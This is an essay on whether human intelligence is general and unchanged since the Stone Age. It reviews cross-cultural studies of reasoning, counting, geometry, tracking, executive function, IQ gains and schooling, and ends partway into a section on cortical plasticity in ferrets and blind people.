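Lucien Lévy-Bruhl and his critics argued about "prelogical" thought using anecdotes from explorers and missionaries. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria wanted experiments. In 1931 and 1932 he led two expeditions to Central Asia, where the government was merging farms into collectives and opening schools. This let him compare illiterate villagers with people who had taken a short course, helped run a collective farm or spent two or three years studying. Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes how his team began with long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, then introduced the tasks as if they were riddles.

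In one task, people had to say which things belonged together. Rakmat, an illiterate thirty-year-old peasant, looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and said that all four belonged together. The experimenter told him that another man had left out the log. Rakmat supposed that the man had plenty of firewood. When the experimenter pointed out that the other three were tools, Rakmat agreed, but replied that nobody could build anything without wood. He evidently understood the category but did not think it was a sensible way to sort things. People with only a year or two of schooling immediately sorted by category.

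Luria also gave the villagers logic problems. He told them that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Then he asked what colour the bears are there. A 37-year-old man said he had seen a black bear and never any others. When the experimenter asked what the statements implied, the man answered that only someone who had been there could say. A young Uzbek who was listening gave the expected answer. Villagers were more willing to reason about cotton, which they knew well. After much discussion, some agreed that if England was as cold and damp as the experimenter claimed, cotton could not grow there.

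Luria concluded that the villagers reasoned well about their own affairs but had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions. He attributed this to their circumstances, not their inborn abilities, although he still called some of the people he studied "backward" and "primitive", as Tribune's *The Science of Social History* (2023) notes. The groups he compared differed in more than schooling. Those who ran collective farms or won places at a teachers' school may have been quicker or more ambitious to begin with. But if the answers depended even partly on schooling, a year or two of it was enough to change them, which suggests that the villagers already had the capacity to reason this way.

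Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture & Thought*, asked whether such tests are "diagnostic" of people's capacities. They interpreted the refusals as reflecting what the task meant to the villagers. Children learn at school that only the stated facts count in a word problem. A villager takes a stranger's question about distant bears as a request for testimony, and thinks it dishonest to testify to what he has not seen. His refusal even contains a valid deduction: only people who have been there can say, and he has not been there, so he cannot say.

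Later experiments support this reading. In Liberia, Joseph Glick asked Kpelle farmers to sort a set of objects, and they put a knife with an orange because the knife cuts the orange. They explained that a wise man would do it that way. When Glick finally asked how a fool would do it, they sorted the objects into neat piles by category, such as food and tools. Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris found in 2005 that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned much better from unfamiliar premises when the experimenter set the problem on another planet. A change of wording cannot give anyone a new capacity for logic, so these people must already have had it. They were less ready than schooled people to reason from a premise they had no grounds to believe. This difference matters because much of science and law depends on such reasoning.

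### Counting without number words

Some failures are more persistent. Peter Gordon, a psychologist at Columbia University, visited the Pirahã three times with the linguists Daniel and Keren Everett, who had worked with the community for more than 20 years. He reported that the Pirahã language had words for roughly one, roughly two and many, but no other number words. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* describes experiments in which he set out some objects and asked people to lay down the same number of batteries.

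Only seven Pirahã took part in Gordon's study, and most of the data came from four men. When Gordon laid batteries in an even row in plain view, they matched the number correctly about three-quarters of the time, even for the largest numbers. When they had to match a cluster of nuts, or saw the objects for only a second, accuracy fell steeply above two or three. But the average answer was still close to the true number, and the standard deviation was about 15 per cent of it. For eight objects that is 1.2, so a person would often put out seven or nine. College students are about as accurate when they estimate numbers. The Pirahã were therefore trying to match the number, and were estimating it as other people do when they cannot count.

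Gordon took his results as evidence that a language can prevent its speakers from having certain concepts, in this case the concept of an exact number such as five. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues tested the idea again by asking 14 adults to match spools of thread with rubber balloons. They also found that the number words were even vaguer than Gordon had thought. As the experimenters took spools away one by one from a set of ten, people began using the supposed word for "one" when six were left.

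| Task | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| Match an even row in plain view | 54 of 56 |
| Match a row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| Match a row that points away from the person | 24 of 56 |
| Match a row after the experimenter hides it | 24 of 56 |
| Match spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

A person who lays out exactly one balloon for each spool, even in a long row, understands that one more or one fewer would be wrong. The Pirahã had trouble when they had to remember a number or reproduce it in a row that ran in a different direction. Frank and colleagues therefore describe number words as a "cognitive technology", a tool for keeping track of quantities across time and space. They suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled around on an uneven surface.

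In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora reported that Pirahã speakers did make mistakes with rows in plain view. They suggested that earlier lessons with number words had helped the people in Frank's study. The teams agree that people without number words cannot reliably match a large number exactly from memory, but disagree about whether they can do so with the objects in view.

The Mundurukú have words for the numbers up to five but seldom count with them. In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) tested 55 Mundurukú speakers, with 10 French speakers for comparison. When shown five dots, the Mundurukú used their word for five only 28 per cent of the time. In one task, people had to choose the larger of two sets of 20 to 80 dots. Even the youngest group of children was right 70.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would give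 50. In another, people watched two sets of dots disappear into a can and compared the total with a third set. Every group was right at least 80 per cent of the time, and the Mundurukú were as precise as the French.

Exact subtraction was much harder for the Mundurukú. They saw up to eight dots go into a can and some come out, then had to say whether none, one or two remained. They were nearly always right when the can had held fewer than four dots, but only about half the time when it had held eight. Guessing would have been right a third of the time. Even a small answer is hard to get by estimation, because it combines the errors in both numbers. The team put the imprecision of Mundurukú estimates at about 17 per cent, so someone estimating six minus four is unsure of the six by about 1.0 and of the four by about 0.7. The uncertainty in the answer is then about 1.2 (the square root of 1.0²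 + 0.7²), which is too large to tell two from one.

Approximate arithmetic does not need schooling or number words. Infants and many animals can also estimate, so the ability is probably far older than our species. Exact arithmetic with larger numbers seems to need some invented aid, and the Mundurukú results suggest that a few number words are not enough without the habit of counting. This fits the claim that people can learn such abilities, because every people that counts today presumably had ancestors who did not. It is a problem for the view that generality means having every ability from the start.

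Daniel Everett and his wife gave evening classes to Pirahã adults who had asked to learn to count, and he reported that after eight months none of them could count to ten. But their failure is poor evidence of what they could have learned from infancy. A better test would be whether a Pirahã child who grew up among people who count learned to count too.

### Geometry without lessons

The Mundurukú did much better at geometry. Dehaene, Izard and colleagues, in *Core Knowledge of geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, showed them sets of six figures and asked for the odd one out. For example, five might show parallel lines and the sixth might show lines that would meet. They chose correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with the one time in six expected from guessing. In another test, they used a simple map to find an object hidden in one of three containers, and were right about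 70 per cent of the time. They had not been to school and had no experience of maps. American adults did better on the figures, which Mongabay's *Indigenous Amazonians Display Core Understanding Of Geometry Finds Harvard Study* (2006) takes as a sign that education refines geometrical ideas.

Recognising a figure might require only good eyesight, so Izard, Pica and colleagues (2011), in *Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group*, asked people about things nobody can see, such as lines that go on for ever across perfectly flat land. They also showed people two corners of a triangle and asked them to estimate the angle at the third. Bownds (2011) reports in *Innate Euclidean geometry* that the three angles added up to about 180 degrees, and that people said only one line through any given point is parallel to another line.

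American children aged five to seven did worse than the Mundurukú, and Medical Xpress (2011) gives two possible explanations. Knowledge of Euclidean geometry might be inborn but mature only at about seven, or children might learn it by moving around in space. Everyone moves through space, so people could share this knowledge without inheriting it. Either way, the result makes it likely that Stone Age adults had similar intuitions, since they moved through the same kind of space. It is weaker evidence of general learning, because navigation is one of the oldest problems animals face, and a specialised mechanism could have evolved to solve it.

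### What foragers know about animals

Tests designed in universities can easily miss what foragers do best. Gordon called the hunting and spatial skills of the Pirahã "remarkable", but he did not measure them. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Melvin Konner instead held evening discussions with !Kung hunters in the Kalahari, asking them about animal behaviour much as they might have questioned fellow zoologists. They described these discussions in a chapter published in 1976.

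The hunters distinguished between what they had seen, what they had heard from others and what they inferred from tracks. They readily admitted ignorance and challenged one another's claims. Blurton Jones and Konner refused to believe some of what the hunters told them, but researchers who had studied African animals later confirmed it. Luria's villager insisted on the same distinction between seeing and hearing when he refused to discuss the bears. This counted against him in a test of logic, although it is good practice in natural history.

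The South African tracker and writer Louis Liebenberg argued in *The Art of Tracking* (1990) that tracking requires scientific reasoning and may be where science began. A hunter can follow prints on soft sand, but on hard ground they disappear. The hunter then has to guess what the animal is doing, perhaps heading for shade because it is tired, and work out where it should have left fresh signs. If there are none, the guess was wrong and the hunter needs another. Liebenberg compares this to how physicists infer invisible particles from their traces. In 1997 Philip Stander and colleagues tested Ju/'hoan trackers in Namibia on the tracks of animals whose identity and movements the researchers knew, and the trackers were almost always right.

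Accuracy alone does not prove that the trackers were testing hypotheses, since years of practice could let them recognise patterns without reasoning step by step. Other writers doubt that such reasoning is science. The biologist Lewis Wolpert argued in *The Unnatural Nature of Science* (1992) that science requires ideas that go against common sense, and that people can have excellent practical skills without such ideas. Physicists, for example, may have to accept that a moving clock runs slow, while a tracker can imagine a thirsty antelope using familiar ideas about animals. The philosopher Robert McCauley likewise considers science rare and difficult, and thinks ordinary causal reasoning comes naturally.

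These critics are probably right that science needs more than a tracker's reasoning. It also needs written records, mathematics and institutions, none of which a newborn could inherit. But Liebenberg's examples, like the Yanomamö armadillo hunt, narrow the gap that Wallace saw between what foraging demands and what people can learn.

Tracking is weaker evidence of generality, because people have hunted for a very long time and could have evolved specialised mechanisms for it. Trackers' later use of computers is stronger evidence, because humans did not evolve to use them. In the 1990s Liebenberg and Justin Steventon developed a program for handheld computers that used pictures instead of words, and trackers who could not read used it to record what they found.

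### Tests of executive function

Psychologists use the term executive function for the abilities people use to control their attention and behaviour, such as holding information in mind, resisting a habit or switching to a new rule. They often assume that these abilities develop much the same way everywhere, though nearly all the evidence comes from places with schools.

In *The cultural construction of “executive function”* (2025), Kroupin, Davis and colleagues gave six common tests to 283 children and teenagers in Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola. The Bolivian children were Tsimane and went to poor schools, where they usually shared no language with their teachers. Some of the Kunene children went to good schools and others did not go to school, though both groups came from the same closely related peoples.

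In one test, children sort cards by colour and then sort the same cards by shape. British children can nearly always switch by age five. The table shows how many children older than ten kept using the first rule.

| Group | People tested | Did not switch, among those over ten |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 76 | None |
| Kunene, good schools | 70 | 1 of 41 |
| Bolivia, poor schools | 73 | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, no school | 64 | 7 of 20 |

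The figure of seven out of twenty comes from a small sample, but adults have given similar results. In the 1960s John Gay and Michael Cole asked unschooled Kpelle adults to sort cards that differed in colour, shape and number. All of them sorted the cards once, but even with unlimited time and explanations, 35 per cent did not find a second way and 84 per cent did not find a third.

The groups also differed widely on memory tests. Asked to repeat a list of unrelated words, 27 of the 76 children in Britain managed more than four, compared with 7 of the 207 children in the other three groups combined. Nearly all the British and schooled Kunene children could repeat at least two words in reverse order. Half the Bolivian children and most of the unschooled Kunene children could not, though the experimenters explained the task up to four times with examples.

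Kroupin and colleagues propose that the tests partly measure a skill that schools demand, handling arbitrary information according to arbitrary rules. They do not think the unschooled children had less developed brains, because that would put many Kunene children over ten behind British five-year-olds, yet ten-year-olds there look after livestock and younger siblings and fetch food and firewood. In other studies, people who do not use tricks such as silent repetition can hold only about four items in working memory. The children outside Britain may therefore have had the same basic memory as British children but never learned the tricks.

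The children were not assigned to schools at random, so families who sent their children may have differed from the rest. The team also accepts that poor nutrition or stress might explain part of the gap. But the difference between the two Kunene groups is hard to attribute to ancestry, and it shows that people whose inborn capacities are probably much alike can perform very differently.

Not every test favours people with schooling. In a 2019 study by Sarah Pope and colleagues, participants learned a three-step routine on a computer before a shortcut became available. The Himba, one of the Kunene peoples, were more likely than Western participants to take the shortcut. Practice in following instructions may help people switch rules when asked but make them slower to abandon a rule that still works.

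Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the data from Britain, Bolivia and Kunene and objected that the tests measure more than exposure to school. Scores rose with age in every group, including the unschooled Kunene children. Among children who went to school, higher scorers tended to do better in mathematics and reading, and some of this link remained after he accounted for years of schooling. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, answered that mathematics and card sorting may draw on the same culture-specific skills.

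That is a fair answer to the point about school marks, but it does not explain why scores rose with age among children who had never been to school. These children must have developed some of the tested abilities in other ways. It would help to know whether the best card sorters were also the best herders, but Kroupin and colleagues knew of no study comparing such scores with success in life outside schooled societies.

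Low scores on such tests are poor evidence of low mental capacity, whether in living people or in Stone Age people, whose working memory archaeologists try to infer from snares and spears. The results therefore mostly limit what we can conclude about whether Stone Age and modern minds are the same. They also suggest that some abilities that seem basic to the mind are learned skills. A general learner could acquire these skills, but they should not be counted among the abilities everyone is born with.

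### The general factor outside the West

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. If g existed only in industrial countries, it might be a product of their schools or tests.

In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) collected 97 sets of test results covering 52,340 people. A single factor emerged clearly in 71 of the sets. In 23 of the other 26, there were several factors at first, but one broader factor could summarise how these were related. On average, the first factor accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in scores, similar to the figure in Western samples.

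So g is not peculiar to the West, but most of these countries have had schools for generations, so the study is not a survey of people without them. Schooling might even produce some of the correlation between tests, if children who get more of it improve on many tests at once. Wray, Kowalski and colleagues (2020), in *Executive functions form a single construct and are associated with schooling*, found such an association in three low- and middle-income countries. The correlations also cannot show whether average ability has changed since the Stone Age, because adding ten points to everyone's score would not change them.

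The general factor, g, describes differences between individuals, not the range of things that people can learn, so it does not measure how general human intelligence is. Cars that accelerate fastest may also climb hills best, because both abilities depend on the engine, but no car can fly. The Psychologist adds that something like g also seems to explain differences in performance among other mammals, from primates to mice. Mice cannot learn algebra, so if they have a general factor, having one is not enough to make a mind general.

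## What schooling and fast social change do to skills and test scores

Peoples who differ in schooling usually differ in diet, language and ancestry too, so a gap in their test scores is hard to explain. A gap between generations is easier to explain when one population changes its way of life within a few decades. Unless many people have moved in or out, a town's grandparents and grandchildren carry much the same gene variants in similar proportions. If the grandchildren do far better on a test, the reason is almost certainly how they grew up.

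Such natural experiments bear more directly than comparisons between peoples on whether Stone Age people had the same inborn capacity as modern people, because they show how large a performance gap can arise when inborn capacity has barely changed. A performance gap is evidence that Stone Age people had less capacity only if it is too large for upbringing to explain.

### A century of rising scores

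The publisher of an IQ test standardises each version on a sample of people and sets their average score to 100. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, collected studies in which the same people had taken an old version and a new one. They usually got a higher IQ on the old version, because it compared them with an earlier generation that had scored lower. Psychologists call this rise in scores between generations the Flynn effect.

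In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries. Between 1909 and 2013, scores rose by about 2.8 points per decade, for a total of 29 points, or nearly two standard deviations. Scores rose fastest, by 4.1 points per decade, on tests of fluid intelligence, such as working out patterns or continuing a series of numbers. They rose slowest, by 2.1 points per decade, on tests of crystallized intelligence, meaning vocabulary and general knowledge.

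Test scores rose at widely varying rates. They rose by about 7 points per decade in the 1920s but much more slowly during the Second World War, and vocabulary and general knowledge have hardly improved since the late 1980s. In rural Kenya, children's scores rose by about 25 points between 1984 and 1998, or about 18 points per decade.

Past scores are hard to explain if these tests measure inborn capacity. Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser's estimate that, by the standards of the 1990s, "nearly one-quarter" of American children in 1932 "would have appeared to be 'deficient'". Nobody at the time thought that a quarter of the country's children were intellectually disabled.

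### Why genes cannot explain the rise

Natural selection is far too slow to have caused the rise. Marriage between people from different villages could have raised scores faster, because their children are less likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful genetic variant, and better roads and growing cities have made such marriages more common. But Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that this could have added only about 3 points in 50 years, even under ideal conditions.

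A stronger test comes from Norway, where young men take an ability test when called up for military service. Their average score rose for decades, then began to fall with men born after 1975. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) compared brothers born in different years between 1962 and 1991. Brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so the younger ones have no genetic advantage or disadvantage on average. Both the rise and the fall appeared between brothers, so neither can be explained only by immigration or by some kinds of family having more children.

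*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (2019) concludes that the results rule out genetic explanations, though the researchers could not identify the environmental causes. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian test results, lists similar reversals in the United States and Austria, and stagnation in Australia.

The trend also depends on the skill. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a conference abstract covering 1909 to 2025, reports yearly changes ranging from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.30. It warns that changes in the tests make such trends hard to interpret. For example, if a word in a vocabulary test goes out of fashion, scores will fall even if people know as many words as before.

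### Flynn's explanation

Flynn thought people had acquired new habits of mind. His best-known example is the question of what dogs and rabbits have in common. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Flynn suggested an American in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That person might know that both animals have fur and suckle their young, but would see no reason to mention it. Luria's villager Rakmat, who wanted to keep the log with the saw, also paid more attention to how things are used than to what category they belong to.

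According to Flynn, school, science and office work taught people to sort things into abstract categories and reason about situations they had never experienced. He called this putting on "scientific spectacles". This change would explain why scores rose so much on Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. His account is consistent with the claim of sameness, since it requires no change in what newborns could learn.

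Flynn's account fits only some of the evidence. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed the scores of 1,187 twins in Kentucky, who took three successive versions of a children's IQ test between 1957 and 1999. One subtest, Similarities, asks what two things have in common. The researchers estimated that an eight-year-old would have scored nearly 18 points lower on the newest version of this subtest than on the oldest, because the standard had risen. Vocabulary showed no significant rise. Flynn would have expected both results. But when the researchers compared children born at different dates, the largest gain was on Coding, in which children copy symbols against the clock. This requires speed and attention but hardly any abstract classification.

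Infants' scores on developmental tests have risen too, and learning to classify things cannot explain that. Better nutrition or health may explain those gains. Pietschnig and Voracek think schooling contributed to the rise in scores but cannot account for all of it, especially on tests of fluid intelligence. They doubt that television and computers were the main cause, because scores were already rising before people had them. Test-takers' greater willingness to guess on multiple-choice questions probably raised scores too.

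Habits of abstract thought can also weaken. In 2018 Flynn and Michael Shayer reviewed tests based on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described stages in children's reasoning. They wrote that large losses at the most abstract stage may come with gains at the more concrete stage below it (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2019).

### Whether the general factor rose

If scores had risen only because the general factor, g, had risen, the gain on each subtest would depend on how strongly that subtest correlates with g. If g rose by one standard deviation, a subtest with a correlation of 0.8 would rise by 12 IQ points, and one with a correlation of 0.5 by 7.5 points. Pietschnig and Voracek instead found larger gains on the kinds of test they classed as less closely related to g.

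Giangrande and colleagues found that eight of their eleven subtests departed from the expected pattern, mostly by modest amounts. Verbal subtests tended to rise less than g would predict, and practical ones such as arranging pictures rose more. But their single-factor model fitted the data poorly by several measures, so it may not best describe the children's abilities. The researchers reject the view that gains unrelated to g are "hollow". Iodine deficiency in early life does not harm abilities in proportion to g either, and nobody doubts that this harm is real.

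Some researchers have looked instead at whether the correlations between subtests have weakened. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* compared samples of German speakers from 2005 and 2024 and reported a substantial decline in g measured this way. This means that skill at one task predicted skill at another less well than before, perhaps because people specialise more, but it does not mean that the average person had become less able. Among older Europeans, *Executive function Flynn effects* (2026) found that the correlations had, if anything, grown slightly stronger, and that changes in scores were unrelated to them.

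The evidence mostly favours gains in particular skills over a rise in general intelligence (g) alone. Such gains are easier to reconcile with the idea that Stone Age and modern people have the same innate mental abilities than a large rise in g would be, although better food and health could in principle have raised g without any genetic change. The gains also suggest that ordinary people can learn more kinds of abstract reasoning than most of their great-grandparents ever used.

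### What a year of school adds

People with more schooling have higher IQs, partly because children who do well on tests stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore used only studies that tried to isolate the effect of schooling on IQ. These studies covered more than 600,000 people and used three designs.

| What researchers compared | Gain per year of education | Main weakness |
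|---|---|---|
| People with similar early scores who then had different amounts of education | 1.2 points | People were not assigned to stay on at random |
| People affected and unaffected by a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 points | The law affected only those who would have left early |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 points | No study followed the children into adulthood |

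Another problem with the first design is that no test is perfectly accurate. Suppose two eleven-year-olds both score 100, but one has a fever and would normally score 108. That child is more likely to go to university and to do well on a later test, and researchers will attribute the better result to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* found that allowing for such errors reduces the estimated benefit of higher education.

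Changes in the law give more convincing evidence because pupils do not choose them. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that compared more than 100,000 young men and estimated that each extra year of school added 3.7 IQ points. But this result applies to pupils whom the law kept in school, and an extra year might do less for someone who was going to university anyway.

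The third design compares children of almost the same age, some of whom have had an extra year of school because of their birthdays. The gain was 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as arithmetic and 3.8 on other tests, so part of the gain comes from teaching the tested material. Researchers also have to estimate how much the children would have improved just by getting older, which is difficult to check.

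None of these designs is conclusive, but they have different weaknesses and their results agree. In the studies of changed laws, the benefit showed no sign of fading by about age 70. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, reported that children with high and low polygenic scores gained about equally from school. Two years of schooling made a larger difference to the children's test results than the gaps associated with either polygenic scores or social class.

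If each year of school added 2 IQ points and the gains accumulated, ten years would add 20 points. Nobody has shown that the gains do accumulate, and later years may add less. But even 10 points would be more than the 2 to 5 points that the change in polygenic scores over 10,000 years might represent. We should therefore expect an adult from any century who had never been to school to do badly on an IQ test.

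Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling raises g or only particular skills. In an earlier study, Ritchie and two colleagues compared the scores of about 1,100 Scots at age 11 and again at about 70. The results were most consistent with education improving particular skills directly, without raising g.

### Reading without school among the Vai

Schools teach reading, arithmetic, a way of answering questions and much else together. Luria's comparisons could not show which of these had changed how villagers reasoned, because the villagers who could read had learned in classes. In Liberia, the American psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate reading from schooling. They had Luria's expedition in mind, according to *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, Spinuzzi's (2018) review of their book about the fieldwork.

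The Vai, a people of the Liberian coast, invented their own script in the nineteenth century, with a character for each syllable. When Scribner and Cole arrived in the 1970s, 20 to 25 per cent of Vai men could read it. These men had learned from one another, without schools or professional teachers, and used the script for letters, business accounts and lists of gifts at funerals. Some other Vai had learned English at school.

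Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. As in earlier work in Liberia, those with more schooling did better at sorting objects and reasoning from stated facts. Men who could read the Vai script did no better on these tasks than people who could not read. Learning to read did not have the broad effect on reasoning here that many scholars had claimed, though it may change the brain.

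The researchers then designed tests closer to what readers of the script did in daily life. They taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Men who wrote letters in Vai gave much fuller explanations and usually began by saying what sort of game it was, just as Vai writers begin a letter by stating its purpose. In another test, people listened to sentences broken into syllables. Experienced readers were best at reconstructing the sentences, probably because the script has no spaces between words and readers often try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense.

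Scribner and Cole inferred that people acquire the skills they practise. Schools give pupils many problems of the same kind, so pupils get used to treating each as an example of a general class. Vai letter writers had no such practice. This supports the view that formal tests partly measure habits learned at school, and it fits Flynn's explanation.

The Vai were not assigned to schools at random, so some of the advantage of schooling may have come from the kinds of families that used schools. The Vai script also had few uses, and Scribner and Cole accepted that people who read and wrote for many purposes might develop broader skills. But on every task, some people who could not read did as well as those who could. People could therefore develop these skills without learning to read, and Stone Age people could have done so too if their capacities were similar.

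### From a semi-nomadic childhood to high office

An extra year of school is a small change compared with what some people in New Guinea went through in the twentieth century. Albert Maori Kiki was born in 1931 at Orokolo, on the southern coast, and spent part of his childhood among semi-nomadic people. He went to a mission school, and the head of the colony's health service later chose him as one of a few promising students to study medicine in Fiji. Kiki failed his medical exams and became a pathology technician. He later helped found the Pangu Party, which campaigned for independence, and in 1975 he became the first deputy prime minister of Papua New Guinea.

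He told the story up to the 1960s in *Ten Thousand Years in a Lifetime* (1968). He dictated the book into a tape recorder, and the writer Ulli Beier edited it. The title exaggerates, because missionaries and traders had been visiting that coast for decades before he was born. Life in New Guinea had also changed since the Ice Age, and people in its highlands have farmed for at least 7,000 years.

In the highlands the change was even faster. Outsiders first reached the area around Mount Hagen in 1933 and found large farming communities that still used stone axes. Paias Wingti was born near there in 1951 and became prime minister in 1985, when some of the people who had grown up with stone axes were still alive.

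These careers show that someone can learn laboratory work or modern politics without coming from generations of people who read, kept accounts or lived in cities. The capacities these people used cannot have evolved for those purposes in their recent ancestors, which is good evidence that human intelligence is general. It is also some evidence that the capacities are old, by the argument from common descent, since people settled New Guinea about 50,000 years ago.

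But the careers of a few successful people cannot show that two populations have equal averages. Even if one population averaged 15 IQ points below another, about one in six of its members would still score above the other's average. A health official looking for a few good students would find some whether or not the averages were equal. Kiki's failure in medicine is no better as evidence, because he was studying abroad in a foreign language after a childhood very different from most medical students'.

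### What would count against sameness

Mass schooling should have revealed any population that lacked a capacity others had. Schools now teach the children of recent foragers, herders and farmers on every inhabited continent. Researchers have not found a people whose children, brought up among readers and properly taught, are generally unable to learn to read or do arithmetic. Finding one would be strong evidence against the view that living populations share the same capacities, and would weaken the argument from common descent.

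An inborn difference in average ability would be harder to recognise, because it would have to remain when both groups had the same schooling, health and treatment by other people. Gaps in average test scores between groups persist in many countries, but so do inequalities in all three conditions. The persistence of the gaps therefore does not show that they are inborn. Even a proven inborn gap between living groups would not establish the average ability of people 40,000 years ago.

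These methods also could not detect a shift of a few points since the Stone Age, because changes in upbringing can move scores by that much within a decade.

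## What studies of the brain and of infants show

Almost any child can learn to read, although human brains did not evolve for reading. The brain may be a single general-purpose learning device, or it may consist of dedicated parts, some of which happen to work well enough for reading. David Buller's argument implies that specialised areas in an adult brain would fit either view, so researchers have studied what happens when part of the brain receives unusual input, how people learn skills their ancestors lacked, and what infants can do before they have had much time to learn.

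### Mountcastle's repeated circuit

Most of this research is about the cerebral cortex, a folded sheet of cells a few millimetres thick that covers most of the brain. Different areas deal with vision, hearing, touch, movement, language and planning. In the 1950s the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle recorded the activity of cells in the touch area of a cat's cortex. Cells directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He called each vertical group a column.

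In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of such columns and that they all process whatever signals reach them in much the same way. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his remark that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, the visual cortex deals with vision only because its signals come from the eyes.

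*The life of the cortical column*, a history of the idea, describes the anatomical evidence for it. Researchers had counted the nerve cells in cylinders of cortex about 30 micrometres across and found about 110 almost everywhere they looked. Later findings fit the proposal less well. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, the main visual area of primates has about 270 cells in a cylinder of that width. In monkeys, the branches of some cells also become larger and more complex from that area towards the front of the brain.

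Equal numbers would prove little anyway, since two computer chips can have the same number of transistors and do different things. Some neuroscientists now prefer the idea of a canonical microcircuit, a standard pattern of connections between the layers of the cortex, without sharply bounded columns. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* notes that the pattern is based on the visual cortex of cats, and that nobody yet knows how far other species share it. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, which defends a repeated circuit, covers only the sensory areas, because there is evidence that frontal areas work differently. This is a large exception, since people depend heavily on frontal areas to plan and solve unfamiliar problems.

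Popular accounts sometimes go further than Mountcastle did. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to brain research, wrote in 2004 that Mountcastle had discovered "a common algorithm" in every region of the cortex. But according to Information Philosopher, Mountcastle claimed only that columns process signals in a similar way. A shared way of processing signals is not necessarily a way of learning, so it would not by itself make the cortex a general learner.

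### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Mountcastle's idea predicts that an area that normally handles hearing could handle vision if it received signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in ferrets, whose brains are so immature at birth that nerve fibres from the eyes are still growing towards their targets. The team removed some of these targets and cut the normal input to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for hearing. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

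In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and others in Sur's laboratory reported that the rewired auditory cortex had cells that each responded to lines at a particular angle. Cells that responded to similar angles lay close together. The visual cortex has the same arrangement, but neater.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired only one hemisphere, so that lights on one side of the ferret reached the normal hemisphere and lights on the other side reached the rewired one. The ferrets learned to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound, and to another when they saw a light on the normal side. When the researchers then showed lights on the rewired side, the ferrets went to the light spout. They could also tell striped patterns apart using the rewired hemisphere, but needed broader stripes than animals with normal vision do.

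These experiments are strong evidence that the input to an area of cortex largely determines what the area does. But switching from hearing to vision may be relatively easy, because both require finding patterns in signals from a sense organ, so the experiments do not show that auditory cortex could take over planning, for example. The untidy arrangement of cells and the poorer eyesight may mean that auditory cortex is built slightly differently from visual cortex, or only that the surgery was crude.

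### The visual cortex of blind people

Blindness provides a similar experiment without surgery. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that the visual cortex of people blind since early life became active when they read Braille. To test whether this activity helped with reading, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted it in 1997 with magnetic pulses to the back of the head. The pulses caused early-blind readers to make more mistakes with Braille letters, but did not cause such mistakes when sighted people identified raised letters by touch. Another team described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although her sense of touch otherwise seemed normal.

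The visual cortex of blind people also responds to speech. Marina Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that parts of it responded more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words in people blind from birth. In an earlier experiment, Amir Amedi and colleagues asked blind people to name a verb that went with a noun, and found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex caused more errors. Grammar and meaning have less in common with vision than hearing does, so this change of use is more surprising than the one in the ferrets. But blind people also use the ordinary language areas, and it is unclear how much the visual cortex adds.

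A few blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues scanned the brains of two of them as they listened to recordings of clicks. Echoes increased activity in their visual cortex but made no detectable difference in their auditory cortex. Two people are too few to support a general finding. The echoes also carry information about the positions and shapes of objects, which the visual cortex ordinarily processes.

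### Makin and Krakauer's objection

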